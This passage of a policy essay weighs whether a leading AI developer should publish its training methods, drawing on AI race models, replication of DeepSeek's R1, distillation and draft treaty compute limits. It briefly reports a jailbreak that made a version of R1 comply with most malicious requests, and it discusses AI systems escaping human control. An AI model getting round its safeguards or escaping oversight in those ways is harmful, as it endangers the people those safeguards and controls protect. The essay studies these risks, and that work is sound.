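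The rival might also get less from the leader's methods than the leader does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an estimated 22,000 for large models. Most of the difference comes from the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute.

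Those models are far smaller than anything a serious rival would train, so we can't tell from the finding how much value a method loses between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress by finding newer models that match older ones with less compute, also has too little data to show how progress depends on scale. If a method's multiplier were 3 for the leader but only 2 for the rival, the lead in the first row would fall to about 9 months instead of 7.

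### What happened after DeepSeek published R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with its weights and a report on its training. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning with rewards based on results that a computer program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. According to Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the company named its learning algorithm and described its reward rules, but did not release its training data or many of its settings.

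Outsiders began filling the gaps almost immediately. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) dates Open-R1, a reproduction project by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, to the same month. Many groups started with the small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek had made these by training existing open models on 800,000 examples, most of them problems that R1 had worked through step by step. DeepSeek kept the examples secret, but anyone could run R1 to produce more like them.

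Zhang and colleagues report that several groups equalled DeepSeek's small models within about a hundred days. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. The starting models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and their sizes are in billions of weights.

| Project | Training examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 32 billion | 72.6% |
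| AM | 1.4 million | 32 billion | 72.7% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72 billion | 76.5% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | 32 billion | 73.0% |

R1 scored 79.8%, so these projects came close to the full model in mathematics. They avoided repeating most of its development by starting with models that Alibaba had already trained and training them further on R1's answers, which they could generate freely because DeepSeek had released the weights. A leader that published only its methods would help outsiders less. Some of the scores may also be too high, because only two of the projects that Zhang and colleagues compared reported properly checking that their training data contained no test questions.

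Other groups tried the reinforcement learning itself, with variations on DeepSeek's algorithm. Small experiments of this kind have become very cheap. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one that cost $5.44 on a single rented chip. The experiment shows how easily people can use a published method, but it was not an attempt to match R1.

GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, spread more slowly. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, found that DeepMind had a better model seven months later. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself took 23 months, with Meta releasing an equally good model in May 2022. Those developers had to train a large model from scratch, whereas the groups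 copying R1 could start with a free one.

Cottier also guessed that publishing GPT-3's training code would have saved Meta about two weeks. He put the saving at about two months for EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time contributors that was building a smaller model. His ranges were wide, up to six weeks for Meta and six months for EleutherAI. If the pattern holds, published code helps a strong rival less than a weak newcomer, because the rival already has engineers who can write most of it.

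### Secrets that have already escaped

By the time a leader offers its secrets, a rival may already have many of them. The method in DeepSeek's report was partly a rediscovery. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier without explaining how to build one. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less compute. Once competitors see that something works, they know where to look. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

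Know-how also moves when people change jobs. Lohn says China's government has used rewards and coercion to bring AI researchers to the country. But the United States still attracts many of the best, and Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring therefore spreads the leader's secrets, but the leader can also learn its rivals' secrets by hiring their researchers.

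Theft may become more rewarding because companies are writing down how their staff work so that AI systems can take over some of the tasks. Lohn warns that this puts tacit knowledge into files that a thief can copy. A rival that might once have had to hire a whole team to get a leader's know-how could increasingly steal part of it instead.

A rival can also benefit from a secret without learning it. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the groups copying R1 did. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this with their models. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, can be enough to distil R1. It says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. It guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

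Chan (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, agrees that distillation helps only up to a point and does not fully explain China's progress. He notes that Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own, such as DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which lowers the compute and memory a model needs to process text.

The combined effect can be seen in how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in 2025 and four in its May 2026 update. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for earlier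 models.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models have recently become much more useful. They say nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

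The measured delays are shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, a tenfold advantage in chips alone should give a lead of nearly 12 months. A delay of four to seven months corresponds to only a two- to fourfold advantage in effective compute. So developers of open models seem to make up for much of their shortage of chips, presumably through copying, distillation and their own ideas.

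The effect can be large. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on a general index of capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148 and used less than a tenth of the training compute. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot had the advantage of building its model later. Closed companies may also have better unreleased models, which would make their lead longer than these comparisons suggest.

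Publication shortens the lead less if some of the methods have already leaked. If the rival in the worked example had already obtained methods worth a factor of 2 out of the leader's 3, publishing the rest would shorten the lead by less than two months instead of nearly five. Like the Americans in 1946, the leader might not know how much had already leaked.

### How a publication ages

A publication describes only what the leader knew at the time. If the leader keeps doing research and keeps the new results secret, it immediately starts to build a new advantage.

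Suppose a full publication makes the two sides' methods equal. The leader's methods then improve 3-fold a year, roughly in line with the estimates of progress above, while the rival's improve 2-fold, including whatever it learns from leaks. The leader's secret multiplier would grow 1.5-fold (3 ÷ 2) each year and take almost three years to return to 3, so a single publication would have a fairly lasting effect.

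AI systems that do research could shorten that period considerably. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published the same month, that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

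Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise the AI systems and experiments still wait for chips. It could also be larger if AI systems speed up the work that people lead.

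There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had contributed. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the OpenAI system completed successfully had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

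METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent assessment of Anthropic's research in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated the work was subjective and covered only one laboratory. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their own work. A rival estimating how quickly an old publication was losing its value would face the same obstacle, because the best evidence would itself be secret know-how.

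The next table shows how soon a publication would go out of date if AI systems sped up the leader's research but not the rival's. The rival's methods improve 2-fold a year throughout.

| Speed of the leader's research | Yearly improvement in its methods | Time until its secret multiplier reaches 1.5 | Time until it reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 12 months | 33 months |
| 1.35 times normal | 4.4-fold | 6 months | 17 months |
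| Twice normal | 9-fold | 3 months | 9 months |

The rival would also have AI research assistants, and if both sides sped up equally, the gap would grow more slowly than this. But the leader in the example has five times as many chips. Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research, and expects this to widen the capability gap within a few years, even if the compute gap stays the same. Most of these companies' compute already goes to experiments. A leader with many more chips therefore tends to find new secrets to replace those it has published.

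How often a leader would have to publish depends on the gap its rival would accept. If the rival accepted a secret multiplier of 1.5, the leader could publish once a year if its research went at normal speed, but would need to publish every three months if its research went twice as fast. Each release would have to be complete, and outsiders would need time to run a new replication test before the next release was due.

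Epoch AI observes that even a competitor that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. A leader that wanted to keep its rival level would therefore have to publish each method when it began using it in a major training run, rather than when the finished model went on sale. Publishing once would be enough only if the leader stopped looking for new methods, or if the rival could find them just as quickly on its own.

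## Whether a closer contest is a safer one

In the earlier example, publication cut a leader's 12-month lead to about 7 months. A leader would have good reason to accept that loss only if the closer contest were less dangerous. People who have thought about AI races disagree about whether it would be, and formal models of such races give conflicting results.

### The case for levelling

Ashutosh Jogalekar and Charles Oppenheimer, a grandson of J. Robert Oppenheimer, draw on the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report to argue that openness can avert an AI arms race. The report's consultants expected the American monopoly on atomic knowledge to end whatever the United States did. If a rival will eventually steal or rediscover an AI leader's secrets, secrecy only gains the leader some time. Meanwhile, the rival can't see how far ahead the leader is and has to plan for the worst, so it may race harder,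 or even attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. A rival that already has the leader's methods has less reason to fear the leader and less to gain by attacking.

Openness also appeals to people who worry about what the winner would do. In 2015 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had overwhelming power. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Musk and agrees that a closer race would make it less likely for one developer to monopolise the benefits. But he doubts that many AI systems would restrain each other. Developers who shared code might all build systems with the same flaw, and competing systems need not stay under human control. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect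 the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

### The case for keeping a lead

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends almost the opposite of publication. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most capable models. It asks the US government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of restricted American chips in foreign data centres, and deter those companies from distilling American models.

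Part of the argument is about who wins the contest. Anthropic expects the countries that build the best AI systems to shape the rules for using them. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems to automate repression and strengthen its military. Someone who shares this fear might oppose publication even if it made accidents less likely.

Anthropic also argues that a large American lead is safer. If Chinese developers were level with American ones or close behind, it says, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

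Anthropic argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, reporting that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

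This evidence could support either side. Chinese developers may neglect safety because they are behind, in which case catching up might make them more careful. If they neglect it for other reasons, publication would give better methods to less careful developers. Anthropic also competes with these companies, so it stands to profit from the policies it recommends.

Publishing methods would not necessarily produce the close race that Anthropic fears. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, that advantage by itself would in theory give a lead of more than ten months. Anthropic and Epoch AI also expect a compute advantage to keep producing new methods, so a leader could publish its methods once and stay ahead, and it would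 soon have new secrets to protect.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how close competition could cause a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster.

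Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without letting the rival overtake it. If the leader wins with a safety level of s, the rival's expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). To win instead, the rival would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − gap, where the gap is the difference between the teams' capabilities. Its expected payoff would then be just below s − gap too. It has no reason to overtake as long as

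s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − gap

which simplifies to

s ≤ gap ÷ enmity

The leader therefore sets its safety at gap ÷ enmity, or at 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The rival then expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win, and no more than that if it overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the rival would expect 0.12 from letting the leader win but almost 0.2 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The next table shows what happens if publication halves the gap.

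| Situation | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After publication, enmity unchanged | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| After publication, enmity halved | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After publication, enmity cut to a quarter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, publication lowers the danger only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. Armstrong and colleagues think sharing could reduce enmity, since they list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust. If enmity did not change, even the rival would be worse off for receiving the secrets. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, because the leader would take more risks in a closer contest and a disaster would hurt them both.

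A leader far enough ahead could publish without this danger. With a gap of 2 and an enmity of 0.8, it could take every precaution, even after publication halved the gap. Publishing would be most dangerous when the leader's lead was just large enough for it to be careful.

Nobody can measure a real gap or real enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out some of the dangers that most concern supporters of openness, such as a war started by a frightened rival. If the leader's AI worked perfectly and the leader used it to dominate everyone else, the model would count that as a success, even though the rival's enmity would partly reflect its fear of that outcome. Publication could therefore raise the risk of an accident and still reduce the total danger, if it reduced the risk of war or domination by more.

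### What a leader can do with its lead

Bostrom's 2017 paper explains in more practical terms what a leader might lose. If every developer had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they would differ mainly in compute and data. He expects more developers would then come close to the best systems, which would take away two options a leader might need.

A closer contest can make it riskier for the leader to pause for safety work. Some of that work may be possible only once a system is nearly complete, and Bostrom imagines that it takes six months. In the earlier example, a leader with a 12-month lead could spend six months on it and still be six months ahead. With a 7-month lead, the leader would finish only one month ahead, and if it had slightly overestimated its lead, the rival might overtake it.

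The leader would also be less able to accept a safer design that performed worse. Suppose a safety method made training ten times less efficient. A leader with 15 times its rival's effective compute could use the method and stay ahead, but one with only 5 times as much could not. Bostrom suggests that the leader might have to accept such a handicap only until researchers found a safe design without it or the leader persuaded others to accept common limits.

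These options are valuable only if the leader uses them. A company could instead use a 12-month lead to win customers, and a government could use it to build weapons. Bostrom shows that a lead gives a developer room to be cautious, but not that the developer will be. He is more positive about developers being open about their safety techniques and goals. A leader could share those without revealing the methods that keep it ahead, but this would do little to reassure a rival that feared those methods.

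### When catching up makes a rival more careful

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes risks because its rival is close behind. A rival might also take risks because it is behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states, a leader and a laggard, that can each deploy a new technology before learning how to make it safe. The result depends on how hostile the states are to each other and how capable the laggard is.

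If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Publication could then lead it to use a dangerous technology it would otherwise have left alone. But if the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard will cut corners to gamble for an advantage. If publication lets it catch up, it no longer has a reason to gamble, so the shared risk falls.

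This second case is the best support in the formal models for helping a rival catch up. It might describe the United States and China, since Anthropic estimates the American lead in models at several months or more and describes intense competition between them. However, the result would favour publication only if the know-how let the laggard catch up fully. A rival with far fewer chips would still be behind after reading everything, and might keep taking risks with better methods.

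*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how people behave when they are behind in a race. Participants in a simulated race repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so one side's risk-taking could encourage the other's.

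The experiment supports the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks, but people playing a game with fixed rules are a poor substitute for governments or companies that could suffer a real catastrophe. It also supports an alternative to levelling. If people respond to their opponent's last move, a leader might reduce the danger by visibly taking precautions while keeping its methods secret.

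*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even cause harm, because states become more willing to use them. A leader that published both its safety methods and its training methods could not assume that the safety methods would offset the risk from the training methods.

### Letting rivals see where they stand

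A rival learns from a publication what the leader can do as well as how to do it, and a replication test would also reveal how much compute the leader used. In race models, this information about the leader is separate from the transfer of know-how, and it can raise or lower the danger by itself.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the model's formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know both. Teams that know neither capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race, but a leader that knows its rival is close behind can see that it needs to cut corners to win.

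But openness can also lower the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend this model to allow for luck. Two states still choose between safety and performance, but the one with the better performance does not always win. The chance that state 1 wins is

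eᵐᵏ¹ ÷ (eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²)

Here k1 and k2 are the two states' performance levels (capability minus safety), e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6.

Revealing capabilities then has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little need to hurry, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when small leads are not very decisive, because the first effect is stronger, but it can be more dangerous when small leads are highly decisive. In one set of calculations, the balance shifts when m reaches 6.

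Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases which suggest that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. But when the Americans learned from the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 that they were behind in a close race, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had allowed to lag. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without prompting its rivals to do the same.

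These cases show that the two effects are plausible, but they do not test the model. The missile rush shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can make a state build more weapons, but not that the state took fewer precautions with each one.

Other work supports openness about capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A firm may hesitate to hold back if its competitor could be secretly racing ahead.

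Publishing know-how, however, makes one benefit of openness less likely. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness has a calming effect when states learn that they are far apart, and publication brings them closer together. A leader that wanted only the calming effect could reveal how capable its systems were and keep its methods secret, but it would still have the advantage that frightened its rival.

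Publication would also make the rival's conduct more important. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which both states run risky tests, so the chance of disaster depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each state then invests less in safety, because it bears the full burden of its precautions but they provide only part of the overall safety. When the two sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.8, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety can fall by 40%.

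### Sharing in return for restraint

The rival can use published know-how however it likes. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager model, by contrast, the leader shares discoveries only while the laggard stays away from a dangerous technology.

An invented example shows why sharing can work where payments fail. Suppose winning is worth 100 and the laggard has a 30% chance of winning if it races now, so racing is worth 30. The leader offers 5 a year for eight years, or 40 in total, if the laggard stays out. Each year out lowers the laggard's chance of winning by ten percentage points. After three years the laggard has received 15 and has no chance left, so the leader can stop paying. Because the laggard can foresee this, it does better by racing at once.

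Suppose the leader shares enough discoveries each year to keep the laggard's chance at 30%. If the leader stops sharing after three years, the laggard can still start a race that is worth 30 to the laggard. The leader therefore has as much reason to honour the agreement in the third year as in the first, even though no court or outside power enforces it. Stafford and Trager add that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

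When the prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. One likely reason is that a leader far ahead has little need to offer anything in return for restraint from a laggard that would probably lose anyway. If the two are almost level, the laggard's chance of winning may be too good to give up for anything the leader is willing to share.

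A leader could carry out its side of this bargain by publishing its discoveries regularly as it makes them, and it could stop if the rival cheated. If it published everything at once and stopped doing research, it would have nothing left to withhold. The bargain also assumes that the leader can share one kind of technology while the rival forgoes another, but a more efficient way to train AI may be equally useful for a medical assistant and a weapon.

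### Why a leader seldom gains by publishing

Even if publication made everyone safer, the leader might not choose it. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each developer decides whether to open its work to others. A developer that does so benefits from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, which helps it recruit. Its competitors also benefit, because they can use what it has released. Each developer cares about its progress minus that of its best competitor:

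payoff = own progress − best competitor's progress

Opening its work improves a developer's competitive position only if doing so adds more to its own progress than to its best competitor's. Suppose the leader has a progress score of 10, its nearest competitor has 8 and a third developer has 4. If the leader opens its work, it might gain 1 while the nearest competitor gains 2, which would cut its lead from 2 to 1. If the third developer opens its work, it might gain 1 while the leader, which would learn little from it, gains perhaps 0.2. The third developer would then be 5.2 behind the leader instead of 6.

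Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that weaker developers have more reason than leaders to open their work. This fits the fact that many of the strongest open models have come from Chinese companies. Anthropic says Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private. The conclusion would lead us to expect this as they catch up, but the need to earn revenue could also explain it.

The basic calculation stays the same when Mladenovic and colleagues let developers choose any degree of openness. A developer opens further only while it gains at least as much as its best competitor. A leader could therefore release a minor tool that attracts useful contributions while keeping its training methods secret. That would be sensible for the leader but would not give up the advantage its rival fears.

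The model shows what a leader would sacrifice in the competition by publishing. It has no term for safety, so it can't show whether the leader should publish to avoid a war or a disaster. The sacrifice might make publication more reassuring to the rival, because a leader bent on supremacy would be reluctant to make it. But the rival would have to be able to confirm that the published methods still mattered.

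### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides usually assume that safety measures slow development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that building human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. It adds that officials might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. If researchers found precautions that added almost no delay or expense, a close race would no longer give anyone much reason to skip them. The choice between secrecy and publication would then depend mainly on the risks of war and domination.

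The simplest models also assume that arriving first matters a great deal. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest final lead decides everything. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If it is right, small leads may be less decisive, and close competition should be less dangerous than in those models. Losing some of a lead would also matter less, which weakens part of Anthropic's own case for defending one.

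The two sides also differ over how long a leader can stay ahead. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* disputes the common belief that powerful technologies inevitably spread widely, citing the history of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, mostly because other governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided not to build them. But the Soviet Union, the most important rival in 1946, built the bomb about four years after the United States did. For AI, the evidence described earlier suggests that rivals catch up in months, though Anthropic thinks the United States could slow them by closing the loopholes they use.

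The case for levelling depends heavily on whether publication would make a rival less hostile, which is the question with the least evidence. Stalin continued his bomb programme while American officials were offering to share atomic knowledge, and it is unclear how much Kurchatov's lecture contributed to the openness that followed. A rival could also start using published methods within months, while its government might need years to decide that the leader meant no harm. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the most dangerous period would then come soon after publication, when the gap had narrowed but the rival was still hostile. A leader could shorten that period by releasing its methods gradually and waiting between releases for signs that its rival was responding.

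## Who else learns, and whether a smaller audience would do

A leader that published its know-how to reassure one rival would also give it to every other government, company and individual. The race models mostly leave out these other readers because they include only the competitors. If telling the rival alone were enough to reassure it, the leader would have an alternative to publication that avoids much of the downside of informing everyone else.

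### More developers, and no way back

MIRI researchers drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

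Publication would bring that next developer closer. In the earlier example, methods with a combined multiplier of 3 saved about 5 months for a rival whose effective compute grew 15-fold a year. They would save 12 months for an outsider whose effective compute grew only 3-fold a year. Publication therefore saves the most time for the slowest-advancing developers, provided they have the skill to use the published methods. Cottier's rough guesses about GPT-3 fit this pattern, since he thought published code would have saved a group of part-time contributors more time than it saved Meta.

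Few of these developers could afford to match the leader's best model, but they might not need to. Scher and colleagues list dangers including large cyberattacks and new biological weapons, and a group pursuing either would need only a model good enough for that task. If a published method cuts training compute by a factor of 3 at every scale, that model would also take a third of the compute to train.

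One argued advantage of publication is that the leader cannot take its secrets back, but this also makes any mistake permanent. A government can stop selling chips if it decides it has exported too many, and a company can close an online service that criminals are using. But if the leader learned a year after publication that one of its methods made dangerous models easy to train, it could only warn people.

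Publication might also make it harder for the leader's government to regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the United States might not need an international agreement if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead. All the most advanced developers would then be subject to American law for a while. Publishing methods would leave the chip controls in place but shorten the period in which American law was enough.

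### A compute limit that allows more than it did

The MIRI draft relies on limits that inspectors can check by counting chips. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would rule out training another R1 the same way.

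But the limit applies to operations, and better methods get more capability from each operation. Suppose a leader publishes methods with a combined multiplier of 3 over those behind R1. A model as good as R1 would then need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods continued to improve 2.7-fold a year, such a model would become legal in three or four months, compared with about 17 months without the publication. If the published multiplier were above 4, the model would be legal at once.

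The coalition could respond by dividing its limit by 3, to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That would restore the old ceiling on capability, but inspectors would have to watch smaller installations, and more harmless projects would need permission or become illegal.

The draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in efficient training, so 16 could do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, half the banned amount. If training methods became three times as efficient, a year's work on those chips would be equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. To compensate, the coalition would have to cut the allowance to five chips, which could be awkward because a single standard server holds eight.

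These figures assume that the methods work equally well on small systems, but some do not. They also leave out the effect of distributed training, which lets several separate data centres work on one model. Scher and Thiergart name progress in algorithms and in distributed training among the core difficulties in verifying any agreement on AI. The two reinforce each other, because a cheater with more efficient methods needs fewer chips at each hidden site, or fewer sites.

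Scher and colleagues expect AI systems to keep getting more capable through better algorithms and software even if nobody trains a larger one, so their draft treaty would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods.

Publication would work against these restrictions, because the coalition would be trying to stop anyone from discovering more efficient methods while its leading member released the ones it had already found. The coalition might still accept a single release if the research ban then held, since it would need to adjust the limits only once.

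However, secrecy could also let developers under the same compute limit build very different models. If the leader keeps methods with a multiplier of 3 secret, it can get from a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP what its rival could get only from an illegal run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Disclosing the methods privately to the rival would remove this inequality without reducing the compute that everyone else needs for training.

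### When publication helps defenders

Publication can help dangerous people, but it may also help those who protect against them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for comparing the two effects. Its factors include whether an adequate defence exists and whether someone outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge anyway.

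Shevlane and Dafoe note that people in AI have borrowed much of their thinking about disclosure from computer security. When a researcher reveals a flaw in a program, its maker can write a repair and users can install it. Attackers may already know about the flaw, so keeping it secret doesn't protect users for long. Disclosure in that field often favours defence, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work. An efficient training method makes both harmful and protective systems cheaper to build, and there is no flaw for anyone to repair.

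Timing matters. Suppose a new training method produces an AI system that finds weaknesses in software. Attackers need three months to put the method to use, but defenders need five because they have to find the weaknesses and then persuade hospitals and power companies to install the fixes.

| What the leader does | Attackers ready | Defenders ready | Period of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | Month 3 | Month 5 | 2 months |
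| Says nothing, and attackers start using the method in month 12 | Month 12 | Month 17 | 5 months |
| Tells defenders immediately and publishes in month 3 | Month 6 | Month 5 | None |

In this example, publication is better than silence if attackers would find the method anyway, but telling the defenders first is better still. If attackers would never have found it, silence would be safest. The balance also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, whereas defending against a new disease might require a vaccine that takes months to develop and manufacture.

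AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in cyber tests, which suggests that defenders with access to the best closed models have about that long to prepare. That interval is already shrinking, and publishing the closed developers' methods would probably shrink it further. Other groups quickly imitated R1's small versions, which suggests that many could use a published method promptly, at least at small scale.

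In the American test, a version of R1 obeyed far more malicious requests than American models did, which shows that a closed model's safeguards can offer some protection. But someone who trained a new model with published methods could leave such safeguards out.

But this evidence is mostly about finished models. Criminals with little money would find it easier to download an open-weight model than to train one from a recipe, so publishing know-how might change little for them at first. They would benefit later, when other developers used the recipe to build better models and gave away the weights. The immediate users would be states and companies with thousands of chips. Some of these are defenders, but a few may be the actors the leader most wants to keep behind.

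### The record of civil nuclear sharing

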